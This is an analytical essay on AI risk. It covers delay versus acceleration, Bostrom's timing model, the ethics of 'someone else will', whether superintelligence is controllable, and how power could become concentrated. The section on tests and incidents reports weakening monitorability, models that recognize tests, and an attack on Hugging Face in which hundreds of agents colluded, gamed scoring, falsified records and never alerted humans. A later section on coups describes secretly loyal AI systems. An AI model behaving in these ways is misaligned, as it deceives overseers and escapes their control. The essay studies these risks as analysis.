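Future generations matter more because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a year's delay would do them little harm. But humanity faces other extinction risks while it waits. If those came to 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end them, a year's delay would have to lower the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people were counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two dangers against each other and finds that humanity could rationally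 accept an AI risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Most of the disagreement is about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, waiting in the original example would be clearly worthwhile at an initial risk of 50% and just worthwhile at 10%. At 2% it would be a mistake, because the year would have to remove more than a third of the risk to justify waiting. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Either view could justify a year's delay if the risk is now substantial. A delay might also raise the risk, for instance if it let less careful developers catch up.

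The measures now under discussion would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock estimate that if companies waited 60 days before using each new model for research, superintelligence would arrive 126 days later. On the assumptions of the original example, that delay would lead to about 21 million deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by about 0.26 percentage points to be justified.

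The last row of the table is the most favourable to speed. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now advances quickly because investors keep spending more, and that a pause would frighten them off. Progress would then depend on slow improvements in hardware, and the chance might never return. If so, a pause could deprive people now alive of nearly everything superintelligence might have given them.

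Yet this argument assumes that AI is not inevitable, at least not within the lifetimes of people now living. Barnett and colleagues cannot consistently say that barriers only delay AI and also warn that a pause might prevent it permanently. They could still fear a very long delay, but then they would have to accept that people can cause one.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom asks how long people should wait to develop superintelligence if they care only about those now alive and set aside exotic possibilities, such as that we live in a simulation. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

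He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well and medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives an average of 1,400(1 − x) years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

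The 97% figure has little bearing on the case for acceleration, because someone who believes that superintelligence is inevitable has already ruled out "never", leaving only the question of when.

For that question, Bostrom supposes that the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and that safety research reduces it at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). People face a yearly hazard of death of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Their expected years of life are greatest if the launch comes after

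t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less.

Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety research makes moderate or fairly slow progress. In most other cases, the best delay is a few years or less. If research moves very fast, most of the work is soon done, and if it hardly moves at all, waiting gains almost nothing.

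These results depend heavily on m₀. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% risk of death each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies that only 0.75% of people die each year. The rates differ because the risk of death is low for most people and climbs steeply in old age. His model therefore makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they would be. The next table applies his formula with each rate.

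| Initial risk | Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait at 2.5% | Best wait at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But the correction still changes the advice in some important cases. With a 20% risk and slow progress, it lengthens the wait from months to about a decade.

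Bostrom tries several refinements. If people care less about the distant future, or value an extra year less when they already expect many, they should usually wait longer before developing superintelligence. If life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight also favours developing it sooner.

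Bostrom's most useful refinement is to divide the wait into two stages. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once developers have a working system but have not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to hurry to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also advises developers to base the length of the pause on what their tests reveal. This advice depends on the assumption that the rapid progress will come and that competitors will give the leader time to use it.

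Bostrom also acknowledges that progress in ordinary medicine could change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. This possibility is a reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive, since narrower AI systems might produce some of the cures first.

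Bostrom is wary of pauses in practice. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. One that exempts national security could push AI into military hands, and a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. He is least worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because the pause would end when a rival caught up, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they got close to building dangerous systems, he thinks the two sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their main data centres were idle.

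In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. This is partly fair, since Bostrom favours hurrying the first stage in many scenarios. But Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and he draws no policy from the models. He told a reader on LessWrong that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. In 2003 he showed that if future people count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

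### Recruiting for an inevitable cause

Drago finds it odd that a company would advertise for engineers to bring about something inevitable. He writes that a person who truly believed it was inevitable would not need to do anything. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Karl Marx, who thought that history guaranteed a workers' revolution but wrote a pamphlet calling for one, and to John Calvin, who preached constantly although he believed that God had already decided whom to save.

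Marx, Calvin, and Barnett and colleagues can all explain why people should work toward an outcome that is inevitable. Marx held that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can make the passage shorter and less painful. Calvin thought that preaching was one of the means by which God brought the chosen to faith. Barnett and colleagues can answer much as Marx did, since they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or to "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". They offer recruits a chance to change when automation happens, much as doctors can delay a patient's death but not prevent it forever.

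The answer is consistent, but it makes Barnett and colleagues responsible for when full automation arrives. If their work brings it forward by a year, they deserve credit for the lives this saves and blame if it leaves others without time to take some precautions. They seem willing to accept this responsibility because they think earlier automation would be good. Drago's charge that belief in inevitability lets people escape blame applies better to people who think their work is harmful and do it anyway.

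### "If I don't, someone else will"

Such people usually say that refusing would make no difference. In late 2026 the question became practical for many engineers. Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Yoshua Bengio published an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. An obvious reply is that the company would hire somebody else.

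The reply is often false. Drago points out that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to raise the offer to $1.5 billion. A company wouldn't offer that much for someone it could easily replace. A whole team matters more. In the earlier example of ten teams working on an invention, losing one team barely changed the chance of success within twenty years, but it would lengthen the average wait from ten years to about eleven.

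A single engineer's effect is far smaller, and people tend to treat very small effects as none. The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued against this in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl and plainly harms that villager. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though no one could detect that share.

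If 10,000 people together bring AI forward by a year, each accounts for 53 minutes on average. At present death rates, more than 6,000 people die in that time. If getting AI sooner would save those lives, each worker can claim to have saved thousands of people, but each is also responsible for a share of any catastrophic risk that the speed adds. Someone who claims credit for hastening AI therefore can't consistently say that their own work makes no difference.

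Glover's bandits each add something to the harm, but in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Derek Parfit described a case in which neither person does. Two people shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

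Parfit's example of the two gunmen fits AI companies that are already racing. If ten of them train dangerous systems, each can say that the other nine would have gone ahead, but the ten together are responsible for the danger. The example fits a single engineer less well, because both gunmen fired, whereas the next applicant for the engineer's job has not yet done anything.

Parfit's reasoning also requires that the harm would not have happened if everyone in the group had acted differently. If the strongest form of the inevitability claim is true, this condition fails, because new builders would always step in. But, as with past inventors, evidence that any one builder is replaceable does not show that all of them are. This is also why appealing to a whole workforce, as Bengio does, makes more sense than resigning privately. A company can replace one engineer in weeks, but it would struggle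 to replace half its researchers if other laboratories were losing theirs too.

If somebody else would certainly do the work, refusing does less good, but that does not show that doing the work is right. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle is still a thief if another thief was waiting behind him. Drago compares the excuse that "the incentives made me do it" to the excuse of following orders. The comparison is harsh because nobody orders an engineer to join a laboratory, but that also makes the engineer's excuse weaker. Keller asks people who speed up AI not to pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

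A better defence is that one would do the work more carefully than one's replacement. Anyone who argues this way concedes that it matters who does the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a case like this in 1973, in which a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons considers a job developing them because a more enthusiastic rival would otherwise take it. The defence is stronger for an employee who fills an existing post than for a founder who starts another laboratory. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can raise the risk of disaster even if it has good intentions, because it gives every team more reason to cut its precautions.

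### Why inevitability does not justify despair

People who expect the worst sometimes conclude instead that if AI is certain to come and may well kill everyone, nothing they do matters. The ancient Stoics knew this as the lazy argument, in which calling a doctor is pointless because fate has already settled whether the patient will recover or die. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that fate may have settled both that somebody calls the doctor and that the patient recovers as a result. The argument fails for AI too, because even if AI is certain to arrive, how it turns out may depend on what people do first.

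*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) starts from nearly the same premise as Barnett and colleagues but reaches a different conclusion about what people should work on. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks derail everything, but that the risks are "not predetermined". He argues that people can therefore achieve more by working on the risks than by promoting benefits that the market will supply anyway. Anyone who agrees with him about inevitability also has less reason to hasten AI.

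Even someone certain that AI will kill everyone has a reason to act, because delaying the catastrophe by a year would give more than eight billion people another year of life. Keller finds "dignity and honor" in even a doomed fight if it preserves a better world for one more day. Few people are that certain of doom, and those who aren't can also work to make extinction less likely. Lowering the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point would save, on average, about 80,000 of the people now alive.

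## Whether very powerful AI can be kept under human control

How far people can lower the chance of extinction depends on whether they can reliably direct, correct and stop an AI system, which is called controllability. If they can control transformative AI, they can still change their minds after it arrives, as Italy did about its nuclear reactors. If they can't, building it may be the last important decision they make, so it matters far more whether they could have declined.

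Suppose an attempt at restraint has a 20% chance of preventing superintelligence and otherwise changes nothing. If a superintelligence would have a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, the attempt lowers the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. If that chance is 50%, the attempt lowers the risk by 10 points. Someone who wrongly believes that restraint is hopeless therefore gives up a reduction in risk that is fifty times larger in the second case.

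### Four combinations

| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | Decide whether the benefits justify building it | Agree not to build it, and enforce the agreement |
| Inevitable | Decide who controls it and how they may use it | Delay it, and keep looking for a way to control it or stop it |

If AI is avoidable and controllable, whether to develop it is an ordinary policy question, like whether to use nuclear power. Countries can reach different answers, and one that chooses badly can reverse its decision.

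If very powerful AI is avoidable but uncontrollable, nobody should build it. Rivals who understood this would be in an assurance game, where each prefers not to build as long as the others don't. But they would have to enforce any agreement strictly, because a single builder could defeat its purpose.

Barnett and colleagues write as though AI is inevitable and controllable. If it is both, a ban would waste effort, and people should instead argue about ownership, law and the treatment of workers who lose their jobs.

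In the worst case, transformative AI is both inevitable and uncontrollable. Even then, delaying it would give people more years of life and more time to find out whether it really is inevitable or uncontrollable. Hastening it would be the worst response, though the usual argument for hastening it is that it is coming anyway.

Nobody knows which of the four descriptions is true. Building an uncontrollable technology would be a worse mistake than holding back a controllable one, because people could not undo it, whereas holding back would only delay the benefits.

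### Different evidence for each claim

The evidence that somebody will build transformative AI concerns incentives, the number of capable developers and the history of restraint, whereas evidence that nobody could control it has to come from how AI systems work and behave. Hall and Héroult's independent discovery of the same way to make aluminium has no bearing on whether a machine will follow instructions. A proof that superintelligence is uncontrollable also wouldn't stop a government from building one if the government didn't believe the proof.

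Competition does connect the two claims. TIME's essay on the "Darwinian argument" for worrying about AI describes a hypothetical chief executive who at first checks an AI system's work carefully. Months pass without an error, competitors that restrict their AI fall behind, and the executive gives the system broader tasks with less supervision until the executive's role is mostly nominal. People could lose control this way even of machines they were able to control.

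Optimists often cite how societies have handled earlier technologies. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford (and is not Anthropic's Kaplan), points out in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that societies learned to regulate railways, aviation and nuclear energy. He adds that they accept over a million road deaths a year because cars are so useful.

That record is impressive, but it depends on what those machines were like. Bad brakes work as poorly during a car's inspection as they do on the road, so testing can reveal the fault. Engineers also survive to study the wreck after a crash, and much of modern safety engineering came from such studies. The record supports control of AI only if AI systems share these features. Many do, such as programs that plan routes or read X-rays. But leading developers now commonly aim to build agents that can surpass and replace humans,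 according to a later essay in TIME on safer AI development. The closest precedents for such agents may be employees and armies, which have sometimes turned on the people who paid them.

### Yampolskiy's case that control has limits

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody will ever fully control a superintelligence. One of his arguments is that people cannot foresee all its actions, even if they know its goals. If a person could always predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is more intelligent.

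Controlling a system does not usually require predicting each of its actions. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves, but can predict that it will win and can switch it off. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chess program can only move pieces. A superintelligence asked to cure a disease might take steps that its owners would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

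Yampolskiy's other argument relies on undecidability. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A similar result holds for harm. If someone adds a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm if and only if the original would have stopped. A checker that could tell whether any given program would ever do harm could therefore also tell whether the original program stops. Turing's proof rules this out in general, so no such checker can exist.

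The usual reply is that engineers have to control only the systems they choose to build, not every possible program. Programmers often write code that they can prove will stop, and they can reject code that they cannot check. In 2009 researchers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. This was possible despite Turing's theorem because they had designed seL4 with a proof in mind.

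This reply refutes the claim that mathematics forbids safe AI, but it does not show that present AI is safe. Developers train frontier models rather than writing them line by line, and they only partly understand the vast collection of numbers that results. Nobody has an exact definition of harm to check a model against. The reply also assumes that people can decline to build systems they cannot verify, which people who think transformative AI is inevitable deny. If unverified systems are cheaper or more capable and somebody always builds them, the possibility of building safe ones does little to keep AI under control.

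Scientific American reports Yampolskiy's view that any solution to the control problem could only be probabilistic. Aircraft safety is probabilistic too, but losing control of very powerful AI could kill everyone. A constant 0.1% chance of such a loss each year would add up to about 10% over a century, so the long-run risk depends heavily on whether the yearly chance falls, as with the hazard of invention.

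### What tests and incidents had shown by late 2026

Anthropic now rates the risk from its own models slightly higher than it did in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In September 2026, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

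These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

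That possibility is serious because it could undermine several parts of the argument at once. If three protections each had a 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a thousand if the failures were independent, but perhaps as often as one time in ten if a single cause could defeat them all. METR (2026) raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, warning that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. In a separate review in May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research and development.

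Developers who cannot be sure that a model is safe have to watch what it does. Often a second AI model reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and blocks anything harmful. For the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, showed that AI systems do not always behave as intended.

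OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Stronger basic training improved the first ability, and later stages of training could increase the second. Both abilities make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect, and monitors can still examine actions. But the results count against Jerry Kaplan's claim that AI is more transparent than ever because users can read its deliberations.

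The most detailed evidence about agents in use comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how OpenAI would score their test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that some agents ended their own runs early to help the group, and that agents tried, mostly without success, to falsify records of their actions. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

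Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which is an impression rather than a measurement. She fears that another equally large jump in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to run a hidden operation inside an AI company and gradually expand it.

The writer Cal Newport draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He blames OpenAI for running reckless experiments, which he compares to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if companies keep doing this, but not extinction.

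Negligence explains how the agents got their opportunity, but not why hundreds of them cooperated in something nobody had asked them to do. The problem also isn't confined to one company. According to The Decoder, METR had reported in May that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had deliberately acted against their users' intentions in 44 incidents. We can't turn that into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Platformer also cites an AISI study in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

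None of this proves that people cannot control AI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and investigators reconstructed much of what happened. But the investigators used an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts and admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### How experts judge the danger

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so estimates of the danger cannot draw on past cases. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is among the most pessimistic. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that building superhuman AI soon would be "a death sentence" if developers used anything like modern methods and understood AI as poorly as they do now.

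Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, estimates a 50% chance that everyone dies, though he does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disputes that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Companies already train models for very similar abilities. He believes what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause now.

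Irving's list of what a system could do makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that a system would cause one. Unresolved disputes alone don't justify 50% rather than 10% or 80%. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. All these numbers are high enough to matter, but none is reliable enough to rule out the others.

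The mathematician Timothy Gowers remains undecided. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument used to be that an AI couldn't want to kill us unless it could want things at all. He now thinks he was relying on initial objections that have well-known answers. One answer is that a chess program beats people without wanting anything in the human sense, because it reliably chooses moves that lead to winning.

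Jerry Kaplan still thinks AI has no goals of its own, so a superintelligence would simply wait for instructions. Gowers has come to doubt this view. Writing the day after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, Kaplan cited the attack as support, because the program had finished its task and "dutifully reported its results". METR's later findings about falsified records make that description hard to defend. He was right that the agents were still trying to do well on a test people had given them. But an agent pursuing an assigned goal can still be dangerous if it uses methods its owners would forbid.

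He also argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because every process reaches a limit. A web browser can become faster, for example, but it cannot fetch a page before the user asks for it. This argument shows that a limit exists, but it doesn't show that the limit is near human ability. His objection that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity does not remove the danger either, since a system with Irving's four skills could do great harm whatever its overall intelligence.

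Newport's main reason for doubting extinction is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. This argument concerns whether and when superintelligence will arrive, not whether people could control it. It is also less comforting than in 2023, because AI systems now solve famous open problems and help with AI research, so the missing ideas may come quickly. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is more cautious. It accepts that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction but calls this unlikely, and it treats massive death from the misuse of lesser systems as a real possibility.

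### Why control may depend on time

Soares warns against building superintelligence soon and with present methods, so even he does not rule out better methods later. If those methods take years to develop, whether people can control superintelligence depends partly on when it arrives.

Suppose the research needed for control could take any time from zero to 20 years from now, with every length equally likely. If superintelligence arrives in five years, the chance that the research will be finished is 25%. If governments and companies delay it by three years, the chance rises to 40%, even though superintelligence still arrives. If there is also a 50% chance that Yampolskiy is right and no research will ever be enough, the figures fall to 12.5% and 20%, but the delay still improves the chance of control.

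Some AI safety researchers want more time for this reason. After METR published its findings, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no laboratory had a robust solution and that slowing down would give everyone "more time and breathing room". Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then founded an institute for mathematical research on AI safety. According to Gowers, he readily admits that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety in the short term than better theory from mathematicians.

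The timing of the extra time also matters. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause assumes that researchers will learn most by testing the finished system. If more capable models are better at recognizing tests and harder to monitor, researchers will learn less from those tests than he hopes. A year spent improving testing and monitoring methods beforehand may then be more useful than a year spent applying them to a system that can mislead its examiners.

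## Concentration of power

Even if AI systems do exactly what their operators tell them, it matters who the operators are. A few officials or executives who controlled such systems might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. If millions of people controlled them instead, some of those people would want to do terrible damage. Guarding against either danger tends to make the other worse.

### When the state no longer needs workers

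*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies take care of ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on taxes gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make its citizens more productive. Technology companies have offered programmers gourmet meals and free laundry because they needed their skills.

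AI that could do every job would remove a government's financial reason to invest in its people. The government could tax a few AI companies instead of millions of workers, and it would earn nothing by teaching people skills that no employer wanted. Drago and Laine add that a preference for human workers would not solve this problem. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

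They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, although an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is weak evidence for the mechanism, because untapped minerals bring a government no revenue, and Congo's long wars explain much of its poverty.

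Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats pay for welfare when they fear a revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to end that fear, which would leave future autocrats little reason to copy Oman.

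Norway is the most encouraging exception. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with capable and fairly honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI follows this pattern, established democracies have much better prospects than the typical oil state.

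Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In the average rich country, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% from oil and Congo about a third from mining. Norwegians and Congolese live very differently despite these similar shares, so a rising corporate tax share would suggest that a government depends more on companies, without showing that it neglects its citizens.

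Even Norway is an imperfect guide, because its government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. There has never been a democracy whose government needed no one's labour. On the other hand, several developers sell AI models of similar quality, whereas an oil field has one owner. Competition between developers could pass much of the gain to their customers, or to whoever owns the chips and land, instead of giving AI companies the huge rents that Drago and Laine expect.

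### Wages and redistribution

Before co-founding Mechanize, Matthew Barnett estimated about a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. As Drago and Laine summarize his reasoning, a large increase in machine labour could make capital scarce relative to labour. Owners of resources in fixed supply, such as land, could take a growing share of output. Machines can also work for less than a person needs to live on.

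A standard textbook model shows how wages can fall while the economy booms. If output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour, then labour earns 60% of output. That is close to labour's share in the United States for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while capital stays the same, output almost quadruples, but each person's wage falls by 60%. Human workers' share of output drops from 60% to 6%.

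Wages recover completely in this model if capital also grows tenfold, unless production also needs land. If land earns a tenth of output, leaving 30% for capital, wages stay about 21% lower even after capital has caught up. Better technology could raise them again, so the model supports Barnett's worry but doesn't show how likely the worst case is.

Barnett and colleagues answer such fears by pointing out that large-scale redistribution already happens. Rich democracies spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other benefits. The redistribution needed after automation would also be affordable. In the example with fixed capital, transferring about 9% of the new output would restore every worker's old income.

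Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence for this reply, since governments spend heavily on people who have stopped working. They do so partly because pensioners vote, and people could still vote after losing their jobs. But today's governments depend on workers, who pay most of the taxes and expect pensions of their own. Drago and Laine also fear that a country that taxed AI to support its people would fall behind less generous rivals. This fear seems overstated if the support costs 9% of an economy that has quadrupled.

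A bigger gap in the reply is that redistribution mostly stops at national borders. Rich countries give less than half a per cent of their national income in foreign aid. If most of the income from AI goes to companies in the United States and China, workers who lose their jobs in Manila or Lagos will have no vote in the countries that can tax that income.

### AI-enabled coups

A government that could do without workers might still need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament through the crowd protecting it.

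Today, anyone who seizes power needs help from many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a small group could manage without that help once machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. An engineer might build a system that appears to serve the state and passes its tests but is secretly loyal to the engineer. Or a few people in a company or government might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

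A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each participant has a 10% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 50 people has about a 0.5% chance of staying secret, while one that needs three has a 73% chance.

Earlier technologies have changed how many supporters a ruler needs. Drago and Laine describe research arguing that scarce bronze weapons let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Cheaper iron later armed large parts of the population, and power spread more widely.

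The argument about coups assumes that machines will replace the people who might refuse to take part before anyone builds similar safeguards into the machines. This is probably its weakest assumption, because generals and legislators have good reasons to resist an army that answers to one person. It is also hard for one group to keep the best systems to itself while the leading developers are only months apart, although a few months could be decisive if AI were greatly speeding up its own development. Plotters would also have to trust their own systems, which might use the coup to take power for themselves.

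Progress on controlling AI could make coups easier, because a plotter would want a machine that obeys every order. The safest military system would refuse some orders, such as an order to fire on a parliament. But whoever decides which orders it refuses would also gain considerable power.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states broadly serve human interests. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of the systems can run without human work. A strike, for example, succeeds only if the employer needs the strikers.

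As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition pushes companies to drop human approval, and people invest less in skills they expect machines to have soon. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can then pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep a comfortable income while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, machines would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to feed themselves.

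Unlike the intelligence curse, this process could ruin the rich as well. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but somehow mostly missed out on the new wealth.

It is much less clear that people would let this happen. Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organized opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. That is plausible, but it predicts the winner of a political struggle that has barely begun. Much also depends on property law. Owners who keep the right to direct their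 machines can still decide what those machines produce, unless they delegate so much that the right becomes a formality.

### The danger of arming everyone

Bostrom's hypothesis explains why spreading powerful AI widely could be disastrous, even though it is the obvious protection against all these outcomes. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

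To show how a black ball might work, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew this in advance.

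The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and has three features:

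- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable mechanism solves global problems of coordination, above all where national security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls that last group the "apocalyptic residual". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

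| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
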